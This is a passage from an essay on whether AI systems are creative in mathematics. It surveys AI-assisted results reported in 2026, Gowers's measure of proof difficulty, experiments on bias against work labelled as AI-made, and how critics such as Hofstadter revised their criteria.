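1. Take a lattice of such points, and keep those whose coordinates all have size at most R.
2. Find a large set of lattice points, U, whose coordinates all have size exactly 1.
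3. Add members of U to the points from step 1. Each addition moves a point by exactly one unit in every coordinate.
4. Keep one coordinate of every point and discard the rest. All the points now lie in the plane, no two of them coincide, and the pairs from step 3 are still one unit apart.

The number of points is at most B^f, and the number of pairs is at least A^f, ignoring a factor of 2. A and B don't change as *f* grows, so the exponent is always at least log A / log B. If B were 100 and A were 110, *f* = 10 would give 10²⁰ points and 2.6 × 10²⁰ pairs, and *f* = 100 would give 10²⁰⁰ points and nearly 14,000 pairs per point. The exponent would be about 1.02 in both cases, whereas the exponent for Erdős's grid keeps falling.

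The hard part is making A larger than B. U has to grow quickly with *f*, and the lattice must not become too sparse. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of number fields in which the relevant measure of sparseness stays bounded. In a suitable tower, an ordinary prime such as 101 splits into more factors as the degree rises. Combining these factors in different ways produces the members of U, and a counting argument shows that enough of the combinations work.

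The exponent in the nine mathematicians' version is about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. It is so close to 1 mainly because they set one parameter so that A only just exceeds B. By their formula, doubling that parameter would raise the excess over 1 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Sawin then improved the construction and reached an exponent of 1.014, according to OpenAI. Even with this exponent, the guaranteed number of pairs passes 2*n* only when *n* is about 3 × 10²¹, while a plain grid has about 2*n* pairs at much smaller *n*. But the conjecture was about growth as *n* increases without limit, so any fixed excess over 1 refutes it.

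### Why nobody had found it

The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, had put this one on a list of the ten best about a month before the announcement. He made the list because AI had solved some much easier Erdős problems, and people had wrongly concluded that they were all trivial. He was surprised by the disproof, but less so once he learned that it was a counterexample and that it generalised Erdős's own grid. In his view, a person could have found it only by meeting four conditions at once:

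- spending a lot of time on the problem;
- seriously trying to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had always said that it was true;
- believing that other number fields were worth a long exploration; and
- knowing enough class field theory, a branch of number theory, to see that existing results would finish the job.

Jacob Tsimerman's experience supports Bloom's account. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often does not work out. He thinks AI may have an edge because it can explore such difficult approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who commented on the result could have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time if someone had assembled them and told them to look for one. That may be true,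 but nobody had a reason to assemble them. Tsimerman also warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

Much of the material in the disproof was already in print. Alon and colleagues trace its key ideas to earlier work in number theory, and note that other mathematicians had used towers of number fields to build error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. They say one new ingredient was letting the degree grow. In Boden's terms, the disproof is mostly combinational, since it joins a familiar grid to familiar towers, a combination hardly anyone had thought of. The objection that AI only recombines existing ideas is therefore true of this proof in a sense, but it does little to show that the proof was uncreative. The number theorist Arul Shankar, who read the model's reasoning, called it evidence that AI can have "original ingenious ideas".

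Wood raises a problem about credit. When people leave earlier work out of a paper, readers assume the writers did not know about it and had the ideas independently. The model's paper left out several closely related works, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of them, so nobody can say how much of the argument was psychologically new to it.

The model's reasoning at least shows that it was not simply looking something up. Shankar reports that it spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through a vast range of ideas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. It also took a harder route than necessary, using a large number of primes where Sawin later needed only one.

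### Gowers's measure of difficulty

When Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, first heard about the result on a video call, he thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. The next morning he learned that the model had found a counterexample, which "came as a big relief". A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, and he could more easily imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky, though he does not say that this happened.

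To make the difference more precise, Gowers describes a measure that came out of discussions in his research group. A proof is hard to find if even an expert would need long hints to reconstruct it. Suppose that the hint is *k* binary digits long and that the expert then needs time *t* to complete the proof. The difficulty is roughly the smallest possible value of

2^k + t.

The first term is there because an expert without the hint could try all 2^k hints of that length. These numbers, in hours, are invented:

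| Length of best hint, *k* | 2^k | Time to finish, *t* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no hint) | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 |
| 5 | 32 | 20,000 | 20,032 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 500 | 1,524 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 20 | 32,788 |

The smallest total is 1,524, so this proof is far easier than it would seem from the million hours it would take without a hint. If an expert could make no progress with fewer than 20 digits, the difficulty would be above a million.

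Gowers admits that the formula needs adjusting. It leaves out the time spent following up each wrong hint and how surprising the hint is. "Look for a counterexample" takes only one digit, but it is worth more to someone who is convinced that the conjecture is true. To an expert who put the chance of a counterexample at one in 16, the hint would be worth four digits. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

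Gowers has the impression that a fairly short list of hints would lead an expert to the unit distance counterexample. One hint, which Sawin suggested, is to try number fields of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about a related Erdős problem would need a much longer list, because it used several surprising ideas, though he says he is "speculating wildly". Nobody has measured either list, so the formula cannot yet be used to tell how hard the problem was. It does distinguish guessing an unlikely idea from doing a great deal of work once one has it, two abilities that people often confuse.

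Gowers did not expect his relief to last. He bet that progress would continue and that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than they had looked.

### What followed

The next famous result took the form of a formula. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to the nineteenth century, is about maps that polynomials define. If such a map is invertible near every point, in the sense that a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, the conjecture said that the whole map has a polynomial inverse. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted this map in three dimensions:

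F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot have an inverse. A reader can check the three points by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the counterexample by computer on the day it appeared.

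Alpöge credited a colleague, Akhil Mathew, with suggesting the problem, and the AI model Claude Fable with the work. The mathematician Abhishek Saha, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, said the Jacobian conjecture was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role up to then. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, on his blog *What's new*, that the map is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

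In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and found that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the idea, but outsiders cannot tell from the published proof whether they did. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution in November. It needs no outside force, and they also relied heavily on AI.

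In October, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most from a single prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's coverage as summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* switches on or off to meet a list of conditions that involve three switches each. According to the hypothesis, the time any method needs must grow exponentially with *n*. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives a method whose time grows more slowly than that, and says that an internal Claude model found the core of it with no human input. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis, which can no longer support them. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that researchers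 posted simpler proofs within days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and produced a theorem on a related question about prime numbers. Scientific American reported at the time that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. Alpöge announced the proof about three months later.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the theorem from it. The estimate limits how far certain sums over prime numbers can deviate in one direction. According to Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the idea came from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a similar statement about a different kind of number system. That argument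 relies on how many times an equation has the same root, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for one by chaining together theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum of length X, and Alpöge writes that this one line will make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Alpöge contributed two ideas to combine, which already worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right version of that setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline also starts with a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. In Gowers's terms, Alpöge supplied some of the hints, and Claude found others that Alpöge did not have.

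| Result | Form of the answer | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance, May | A family of point sets | OpenAI staff chose a list of problems; other people simplified the proof afterwards |
| Jacobian, July | A formula | Mathew suggested the problem and Alpöge gave it to the model |
| Navier–Stokes, September | A flow that breaks down | Disputed |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October | A faster algorithm | None in finding the core of Claude's version, according to Anthropic |
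| Navier–Stokes, November | A flow that breaks down with no outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge worked with AI |
| Riemann, November | A proof that no exception exists | Alpöge chose and guided the approach |

The first five answers are all constructions of things that people had doubted or denied could exist, the type of result that left Gowers relieved. But the Riemann proof has to rule out every possible exception, and nobody finds an argument like that by testing examples. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that people had for decades named this problem in advance as the sign to watch for. That makes the result less open to the suspicion that companies pick famous problems that turn out to be easy for AI.

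Gowers therefore seems to have won his bet within six months. Human help complicates this a little, because an expert steered the AI for a long time on the hardest result. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, note that reports of such results differ in how much people were involved and how much the reports disclosed, which makes it hard to tell what produced each success. But the single-prompt results of October involved far less guidance, and a theorem proved with an expert's help can still contain ideas that came only from the AI.

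### Posing questions

The researcher who spoke to Häggström would not have been impressed by any of this, because no AI had come up with a question on par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies that current AI can hardly meet such a standard. An open problem gains that much prestige through a social process that takes years, and the best models have been capable of independent mathematical research for less than a year.

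This is a good answer to the demand as the researcher put it, because Bernhard Riemann's remark of 1859 would have failed the same test in 1860. AI may still not ask good questions, but the lack of a famous one is little evidence either way. A fairer test would be whether specialists choose to work on questions that an AI has posed, which could take months instead of decades.

Some experts expect AI to do more than solve existing problems. In May, Gowers guessed that AI would soon be very good at asking interesting questions, formulating definitions and building theories. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Tsimerman predicted in July that AI would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. It argues that solved problems do not justify this prediction, and that people who expect machines to replace mathematicians wrongly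 assume that the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems. It is right that answering a question is a different achievement from asking one.

Solving problems and choosing them are not entirely separate, though. Anyone looking for a long proof has to pose many smaller questions, such as what happens if the degree of the field keeps growing. Claude's August theorem is also a small step towards choosing a question. Anthropic describes it as an unintended by-product of the request to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and says Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper. These are modest examples, and nobody has yet shown that an AI can set the direction of a field of research.

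### Proofs that nobody understands

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." This lack of understanding is the basis for calling the proof an empty triumph. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has a special status because, at least in principle, each reader can go through it and see that the theorem holds without having to trust anyone. For most of history, a mathematician also had to grasp the key ideas to prove a theorem.

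Tao takes a similar view of what mathematicians want, but describes it as a series of stages. Someone has to find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result enters the standard theory of the subject, often in a different form, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". When proofs were scarce, people could treat the first stage as a stand-in for the rest. Tao thinks AI will now produce proofs faster than people can digest them, and that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

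He also doubts that better writing by AI would be enough. A human author's proof usually shows where the difficulty was, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. AI text can present routine and hard steps equally smoothly, which makes it hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

The strength of the objection depends on the result. The unit distance disproof now takes a few pages, and Shankar calls it a very "human" proof. The Jacobian counterexample fits on a line. The objection does apply to the Riemann proof for now. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems, but it leaves thirteen intermediate statements unproved. Rubinstein also repeated the computer checks independently, and a second checking program found no errors.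 Readers therefore have to trust the software, but not Alpöge or Anthropic.

AI proofs may also be harder to digest because they differ in style. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had models prove propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and compared the earlier results each proof relied on. By this measure, AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human proofs. The gap was more likely to appear for propositions with more complex proofs.

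"Empty" is too strong a word even for the Riemann proof. As Yates points out, mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and all of them now hold without the "if". This is valuable whether or not anyone knows why the hypothesis is true. And if the proof contains a new idea, the idea was there before anyone understood it. De Toffoli and Duede have identified something mathematicians want and do not yet have, which is different from saying that the machine did nothing creative.

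### Choosing what matters

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians should decide what counts as good research and feel free to change their minds. All theorems are equally true, so a theorem's importance comes from the value people give it. If someone invented alchemy, he writes, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts when gold lost its value the same day. He allows that AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but says that a machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*".

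This is true, but mostly because the claim is about what matters to mathematicians. Physicists cannot decide that either, and nobody thinks them less creative for it. Braverman says that humans are the reference point and not runners in a race, so his claim is about who has the authority to decide what matters, not about a test that AI has failed.

When proofs become easy to produce, finding one is less impressive and earns less credit. But knowing that a particular theorem is true may be worth as much as before, just as gold would still conduct electricity if it became cheap. Boden's requirement that a creative idea be valuable seems to concern what the idea is good for, so having more proofs need not make each one less creative.

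### Creative products and creative approaches

Duede's own paper makes the subtler objection that a valuable solution may come from an uncreative approach. For example, to add the numbers from 1 to 100, Carl Friedrich Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, and got 50 pairs that each add up to 101. A computer adds the numbers one after another. Both get 5,050, but only Gauss noticed anything about the structure of the problem.

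Duede then defines disciplinary creativity as the creative use of a field's own expertise to solve a problem that its experts value. He thinks the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem could qualify, although it relied on a computer. The theorem is that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used mathematical reasoning to reduce infinitely many cases to a finite list, and the computer only carried out the checks they had planned.

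Duede does not consider FunSearch mathematically creative. Its language model had no special training in mathematics, only the evaluator contained anything specific to cap sets, and the same loop can work on quite different problems. Duede accepts that the approach is probably creative in a general or engineering sense, but says it displaces mathematical creativity instead of exercising it.

This describes FunSearch fairly but does not fit the results of 2026 well. The unit distance disproof depends throughout on algebraic number theory, and the model chose those tools itself. It solved a problem that mathematicians had valued for 80 years. If its approach was creative at all, it seems to meet every part of Duede's definition. The model tried a great many ideas, but there are far too many possible constructions to check one by one, and Shankar thought its choices might show good intuition.

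A defender of the objection could say that the expertise belongs to the people whose papers the model learned from. Victor Wang, another of the nine, asks whether the mathematicians who worked on towers of number fields ever had such a use in mind. But Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Duede's main example of disciplinary creativity, also relied on other people's theorems. These results would still not satisfy Franceschelli and Musolesi, who require a change of paradigm. Duede requires less. His main worry is that if a machine can apply a field's expertise creatively, the person who types the prompt may not need any.

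## How judges and critics change their criteria

People who played down AI's mathematical results mostly did so by explaining what proof, importance or creativity really requires. A single statement like this rarely shows whether the speaker has changed a standard or only spelled one out. Experiments can help distinguish the two, because researchers control what judges know about AI before the judges rate anything. Old predictions can also help, since they record what someone required before a machine achieved it.

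*The Lovelace Effect*, a study of why audiences see machines as creative, points out that Lovelace's warning against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine was partly about human judgement. She wrote that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing at first and later, "by a sort of natural reaction", to undervalue it when they find that they had expected too much.

### What people call essential after reading about AI

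The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published the best-known experiments on this kind of reaction in 2023, in five studies with 5,111 participants. They first sorted 20 human attributes into attributes that people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and ones that people regard as distinctively human, such as humour, beliefs and having a personality. In the main test, according to Stanford's business school, where Monin teaches, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, and then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. The people who had read about AI gave the distinctively human attributes higher ratings. In another of the studies, merely mentioning AI's advances produced the effect.

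In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin explain that reading about AI made people value personality and beliefs more, but did not make them rate attributes humans share with AI, such as logic and language, as any less essential. They call this the AI effect, although the term usually also implies that people value an ability less once machines have it.

The change in criteria may be reasonable. Someone who has just read about motorcycles may say that pedals are essential to a bicycle, because the comparison brings out what makes a bicycle different. The studies also compared different groups of people, so they cannot show that any one person abandoned a standard. Participants answered before ChatGPT was widely known, when humour still seemed unique to humans.

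*Moving the Goal Posts* addresses creativity more directly, using discussions in Reddit's art forums and critics' reviews on Artnet, an art website. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, both forum users and critics gave more weight to criteria that do not apply to AI, relative to criteria that do. This before-and-after comparison cannot show that ChatGPT was the cause, especially since image generators had become popular a few months earlier.

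The same researchers also ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan before collecting the data. Some participants rated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others rated only human-made sculptures. Those who had rated the AI-made sculpture first gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI when they judged the human-made one. This is better evidence that seeing AI work causes the change in criteria, and it suggests that the change could affect human artists too. For example, a sculptor with superb technique but little to say about the work might get lower ratings from judges who have just seen a machine's technique.

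### The same work under a different label

Researchers test for bias against AI more directly by showing people the same work and changing only who they say made it. *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers* (Magni, Park and Chao, 2023) reports four such studies. The last column below gives the gap in average creativity ratings in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). A positive number means people rated the work higher when they thought a person had made it.

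| Work | Participants | Did each person see both labels? | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Aboriginal paintings | 131 | Yes | 0.26 |
| Advertising posters | 303 | No | 0.03 |
| Ideas for start-up companies | 802 | No | −0.01 |
| Australian Aboriginal paintings | 808 | Yes | 0.54 |

People marked AI down for paintings but not for posters or business ideas, so the bias may be mainly about art. But the painting studies also differed in that their participants saw some works with each label, and seeing both labels may encourage people to distinguish between them. The four studies cannot separate these explanations.

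A larger experiment found a bias against work labelled as AI-made, even though the work was not art and each participant saw only one label. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes how Nikolova and colleagues (2026) showed three slogans about drinking more water to 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. They told half the participants that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the other half that AI software had. The second group rated the slogans as less creative and less persuasive. They were also less willing to propose a slogan of their own, by 3.4 percentage points. Perhaps the bias outside art is just small and easy to miss.

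The evidence on fiction also changed as it grew. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), Raj, Berg and Seamans reported that an AI label had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories. Their later paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, covers 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people and finds that the label consistently lowered ratings. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* puts the average drop at 6.2%. In the first four experiments, the gap in creativity ratings was about 0.16 to 0.23 standard deviations. A gap of 0.2 would move a story from an average rating to about the 42nd percentile.

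Raj and colleagues tried to find out what makes the penalty larger or smaller, and mostly failed. In one experiment, giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger, but this did not happen in either of two repeats. They also told some readers that prize-winning stories written by people were by an AI, and those readers liked the stories less. The drop was about the same when readers thought a person had written the story with AI's help.

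In *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students*, Xiong, Hou and colleagues (2026) first had students rate unlabelled three-line poems and oil paintings. The students rated the AI's poems as more creative than people's and saw no difference between the paintings. They correctly guessed who had made each work 55% of the time for poems and 41% for paintings, and they gave lower ratings to works they thought were AI's. These lower ratings may not show bias, because a student may have guessed "AI" after deciding that a painting was poor. But a further experiment with assigned labels also found a bias against works labelled as AI's. The bias was smaller among students who had more experience of AI or who studied science and technology.

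One likely reason for the bias is that people think AI puts in less effort. Magni and colleagues found this in both studies that measured it. In the last study, they also told participants how long each painting had taken. A longer time raised creativity ratings by 0.13 standard deviations, much less than the human label did. People rated a quick painting by a person above a slow one by an AI, so effort cannot fully explain the bias. Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation because lower authenticity ratings statistically accounted for the penalty wherever they measured it.

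On a strict product view, all this is error, because the label does not change the story. On the process view, a label can be relevant. Magni and colleagues told participants that the AI had learned from Aboriginal artists' paintings, so participants could reasonably suspect it of copying and rate its work as less original. That reasoning does not justify the drop in enjoyment that several of Raj and colleagues' experiments also found. Nor does it make the ratings accurate, since the readers of the prize-winning stories drew conclusions about a process that had never taken place.

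Presentation can also work in a machine's favour. *The Lovelace Effect* recalls the Mechanical Turk of 1770, a life-sized figure in a turban and robe that seemed to play masterful chess while a human player hid inside. The paper argues that whether people see a system as creative depends on the setting in which they meet it as well as on what it can do.

### Counting the phrase "creative AI"

While judges in experiments mark AI down, writers increasingly use the phrase "creative AI". Pearson and colleagues counted "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" in Google's collection of digitised books, and found that the use of "creative AI" rose sharply from about 2017. They also found a recent rise in a 23.5-billion-word collection of online newspapers and magazines.

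Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that an author may use the phrase "creative AI" to deny that such a thing exists, or without much thought. The phrase can also mean AI for creative work, just as "creative software" means software for designers, and few people think a drawing program is creative. Writers also mentioned AI of every kind more often after 2017, so the phrase could have become more common without anyone becoming more willing to call a given system creative. A better measure would be the share of statements about AI that call it creative. Both graphs also end in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared.

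The counts are therefore compatible with the labelling experiments, because people may use the phrase increasingly often and still like a story less when they hear that an AI wrote it.

### Hofstadter on chess

None of this evidence tracks one person over time, which is necessary to identify a goalpost shift. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter left an unusually full record of his views. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He thought any program that good would be a program "of general intelligence", and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He reasoned that intelligence at this level depends on being able to step back from the task.

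In February 1996, Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match. Hofstadter told a reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, since one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. He now ranked chess below music and literature, which he thought needed a soul.

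This is a goalpost shift by the definition used here, but Hofstadter made it honestly. He stated his earlier view, said it was wrong and explained what had changed his mind. His explanation was also good, since Deep Blue had won by brute-force search and could only play chess. In The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), an extract from a magazine profile, he objects that most AI researchers want machines to perform by any means available, while he wants to know what thinking is. By then he was clearly judging the process.

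The computer scientist Ernest Davis reacted differently to the same match. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he called the 1979 prediction "thoroughly disproved", but thought that Hofstadter's deeper point had survived. Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game, finding and exploiting Deep Blue's weaknesses. Deep Blue could not say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one, or even what checkmate was. Davis added that this point would remain even if a later program beat every human player, as one did the following year.

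### Hofstadter on music

Hofstadter was already using music as a criterion in 1979, so he did not invent it to replace chess when he chose it in 1996. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he quotes what he wrote in 1979, when he expected "no new kinds of beauty" from composing programs for a long time. He also called it a "grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit" to think that a cheap, mass-produced music box might soon produce pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written had they lived longer.

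The second of these tests was challenged soon after 1979. David Cope, a composer and professor of music, began work in 1981 on a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. According to the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*, he wanted it to write music in his style so that he could say "ah, I wouldn't do that!" and then do what he would do instead.

EMI takes in a set of pieces by one composer, chops them up and reassembles the fragments into a new piece. Two rules limit what can go where:

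- Each voice has to flow from note to note much as it does in the originals.
- Each fragment has to come at a point in the new piece similar to the one it had in its source.

Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece must fit its neighbours and make sense in the picture, and either rule would achieve little without the other.

In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, Hofstadter recalls finding an EMI mazurka in the style of Chopin in one of Cope's books in spring 1995. He knew all of Chopin's 50 or 60 mazurkas very well and was sure that nobody could fool him. After playing the piece several times, he was "truly shaken". He might not have accepted it as a lost work by Chopin, but he would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it.

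He began playing EMI's music in his lectures. When he asked audiences to tell its imitations of Bach from real Bach, about a third usually got it wrong. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, nearly all the composition and theory teachers took EMI's mazurka for Chopin's and Chopin's for the computer's. These were informal votes on a few short pieces, and somebody had chosen which of EMI's pieces to play, but the Eastman teachers were highly expert judges.

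Hofstadter kept the mazurka as a test and considered lowering his opinion of what it tested. He listed three conclusions he feared he might have to accept: that Chopin was shallower than he had thought, that music was, or that the human mind was. He could have said that a mazurka was too easy, but he writes that dismissing EMI as trivial would have been "cowardly and dishonest". He had already gone through the same reassessment with chess. This response is close to the AI effect, but it differs from replacing one criterion with another.

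EMI's mazurka did not disprove the other half of Hofstadter's 1979 prediction, about new kinds of beauty, because EMI was designed to make its music out of Chopin's. A listener who heard the mazurka and asked for a new kind of beauty would have been repeating a demand Hofstadter had published 16 years earlier.

### Hofstadter in 2023

Hofstadter had also been a sharp critic of earlier language models. The Decoder reports that chess, Go, machine translation and computer-written poetry then shook his belief that machines would stay well behind people for a long time. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview, he rejects the view that chatbot output is inherently meaningless.

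Hofstadter's argument rests on a criterion he had held for decades. In the 1960s he wrote a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences, and he wondered why his own sentences meant something and the program's did not. He concluded that symbols have meaning when they reliably track things in the world, an idea he developed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In the interview, he judged that today's systems do this "a great deal". They still produced nonsense at times, and he had seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, although 4 is such a number. But he felt he had to start granting them meaning, and with it ideas, thinking and some degree of consciousness.

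The last steps are open to doubt, since a system's words might track the world without the system feeling anything. But Hofstadter kept his old criterion for meaning even when machines seemed to meet it. Although he had changed his criterion on chess, it would be unfair to describe him simply as someone who always changes his criteria.

### Dreyfus, Hassabis and the crowd of critics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is reputed to have backed away from his claims about computer chess. In a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later, a program called Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus answered that he had described the programs of the day and had not predicted that they would stay bad.

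His reply is fair, since "no program can yet" describes the programs of the time and doesn't set a test for later ones. But he had used the programs' poor play to support a larger argument, that good players see which part of the board matters without counting out the moves and that computers can't do this. If weak chess programs were evidence for that argument, strong ones were at least some evidence against it.

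DeepMind's Demis Hassabis set his standard early. By 2022 he was describing three levels of creativity:

- Interpolation produces something typical of the examples, such as a new picture of a cat from a million pictures of cats.
- Extrapolation goes beyond the examples. He puts AlphaGo's move 37 here.
- Invention would be coming up with a game as good as Go, and not just a good move in it.

Hassabis has since suggested another test of invention, whether a system that knew only the physics of the early twentieth century could arrive at general relativity. This is a new example of the same third level. He also had less reason than most to play down machines, since he was placing his own company's best-known achievement on the second level. He is therefore not changing his criteria when he says that AI has yet to reach the third.

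Critics can seem to change their criteria when only the people being quoted have changed. Suppose there are 100 critics and five criteria, from winning at chess to posing a great question, with 20 critics holding each. Each time a machine meets a criterion, the 20 who held it concede and stop giving interviews, while journalists go on quoting the rest. To a reader, "the critics" would seem to have changed their criterion four times, although all 100 kept to what they had said. Differences between the views of Dreyfus in 1965, Kelly in 2019 and the researcher whom Häggström met in 2026 therefore don't show that any of them changed criteria. Showing that would require an earlier statement by the same person.

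### When a change is justified

Hofstadter was right to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. He had picked it because he thought only a general intelligence could master it, and Deep Blue showed that this was false. Keeping the test would have led to the absurd conclusion that Deep Blue had general intelligence. A criterion is often a stand-in for something harder to observe, and a machine may satisfy the stand-in without having the thing itself. It is then sensible to change the criterion, just as it is sensible for teachers to change an exam that pupils can pass by memorising old papers.

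But anyone can say this after any success. Three questions help to tell a better exam from an excuse:

1. Did the critic state the new criterion before the machine's success?
2. Does it follow from the reason they gave for the old one?
3. Could any result satisfy it?

| Criterion | Stated beforehand? | Follows from the old reason? | Could a result satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, 1996: answer simple questions about chess | Yes, before Kasparov lost a match | Yes, it tests for general understanding | Yes, and chatbots now do so |
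| Hofstadter, 1996: music and literature instead of chess | Yes for music, in 1979 | Only loosely, since he now stressed emotion | Yes |
| Hassabis: invention | Yes, by 2022 | Yes, it is the next level of the same scale | Yes, though people would argue about the result |
| Runco, 2023: authenticity and intention | No, though psychologists had long studied motivation | Partly | Not if intention requires consciousness |
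| Häggström's acquaintance, 2026: a question on par with the Riemann hypothesis | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, but perhaps only after decades |
| De Toffoli and Duede, 2026: a proof that people can understand | Only if mathematicians already meant this by "proof" | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if someone writes one |

A "no" to the first question is a warning sign but not a refutation. People often discover what they care about only when they see a case that lacks it, and few would have thought of the bishop question before seeing a chess champion that could not answer it. Still, a prediction carries more weight, such as Gowers's bet in May that his relief about the unit distance problem would not last.

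A critic who dismissed Deep Blue because its method was useful only for chess would naturally ask next for a more general method. AlphaZero learned three games with nearly the same design, so that critic should give it more credit than Deep Blue, even if it still falls well short of general intelligence. A critic who instead complains that AlphaZero doesn't enjoy winning is raising a different objection, which may well matter but was not the reason for dismissing Deep Blue.

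If the answer to the third question is no, the criterion is not a test. The intentional agency condition is such a criterion for anyone who believes that no computer is conscious. That position is respectable, but a critic who holds it should say so at the start.

### What a pass is worth

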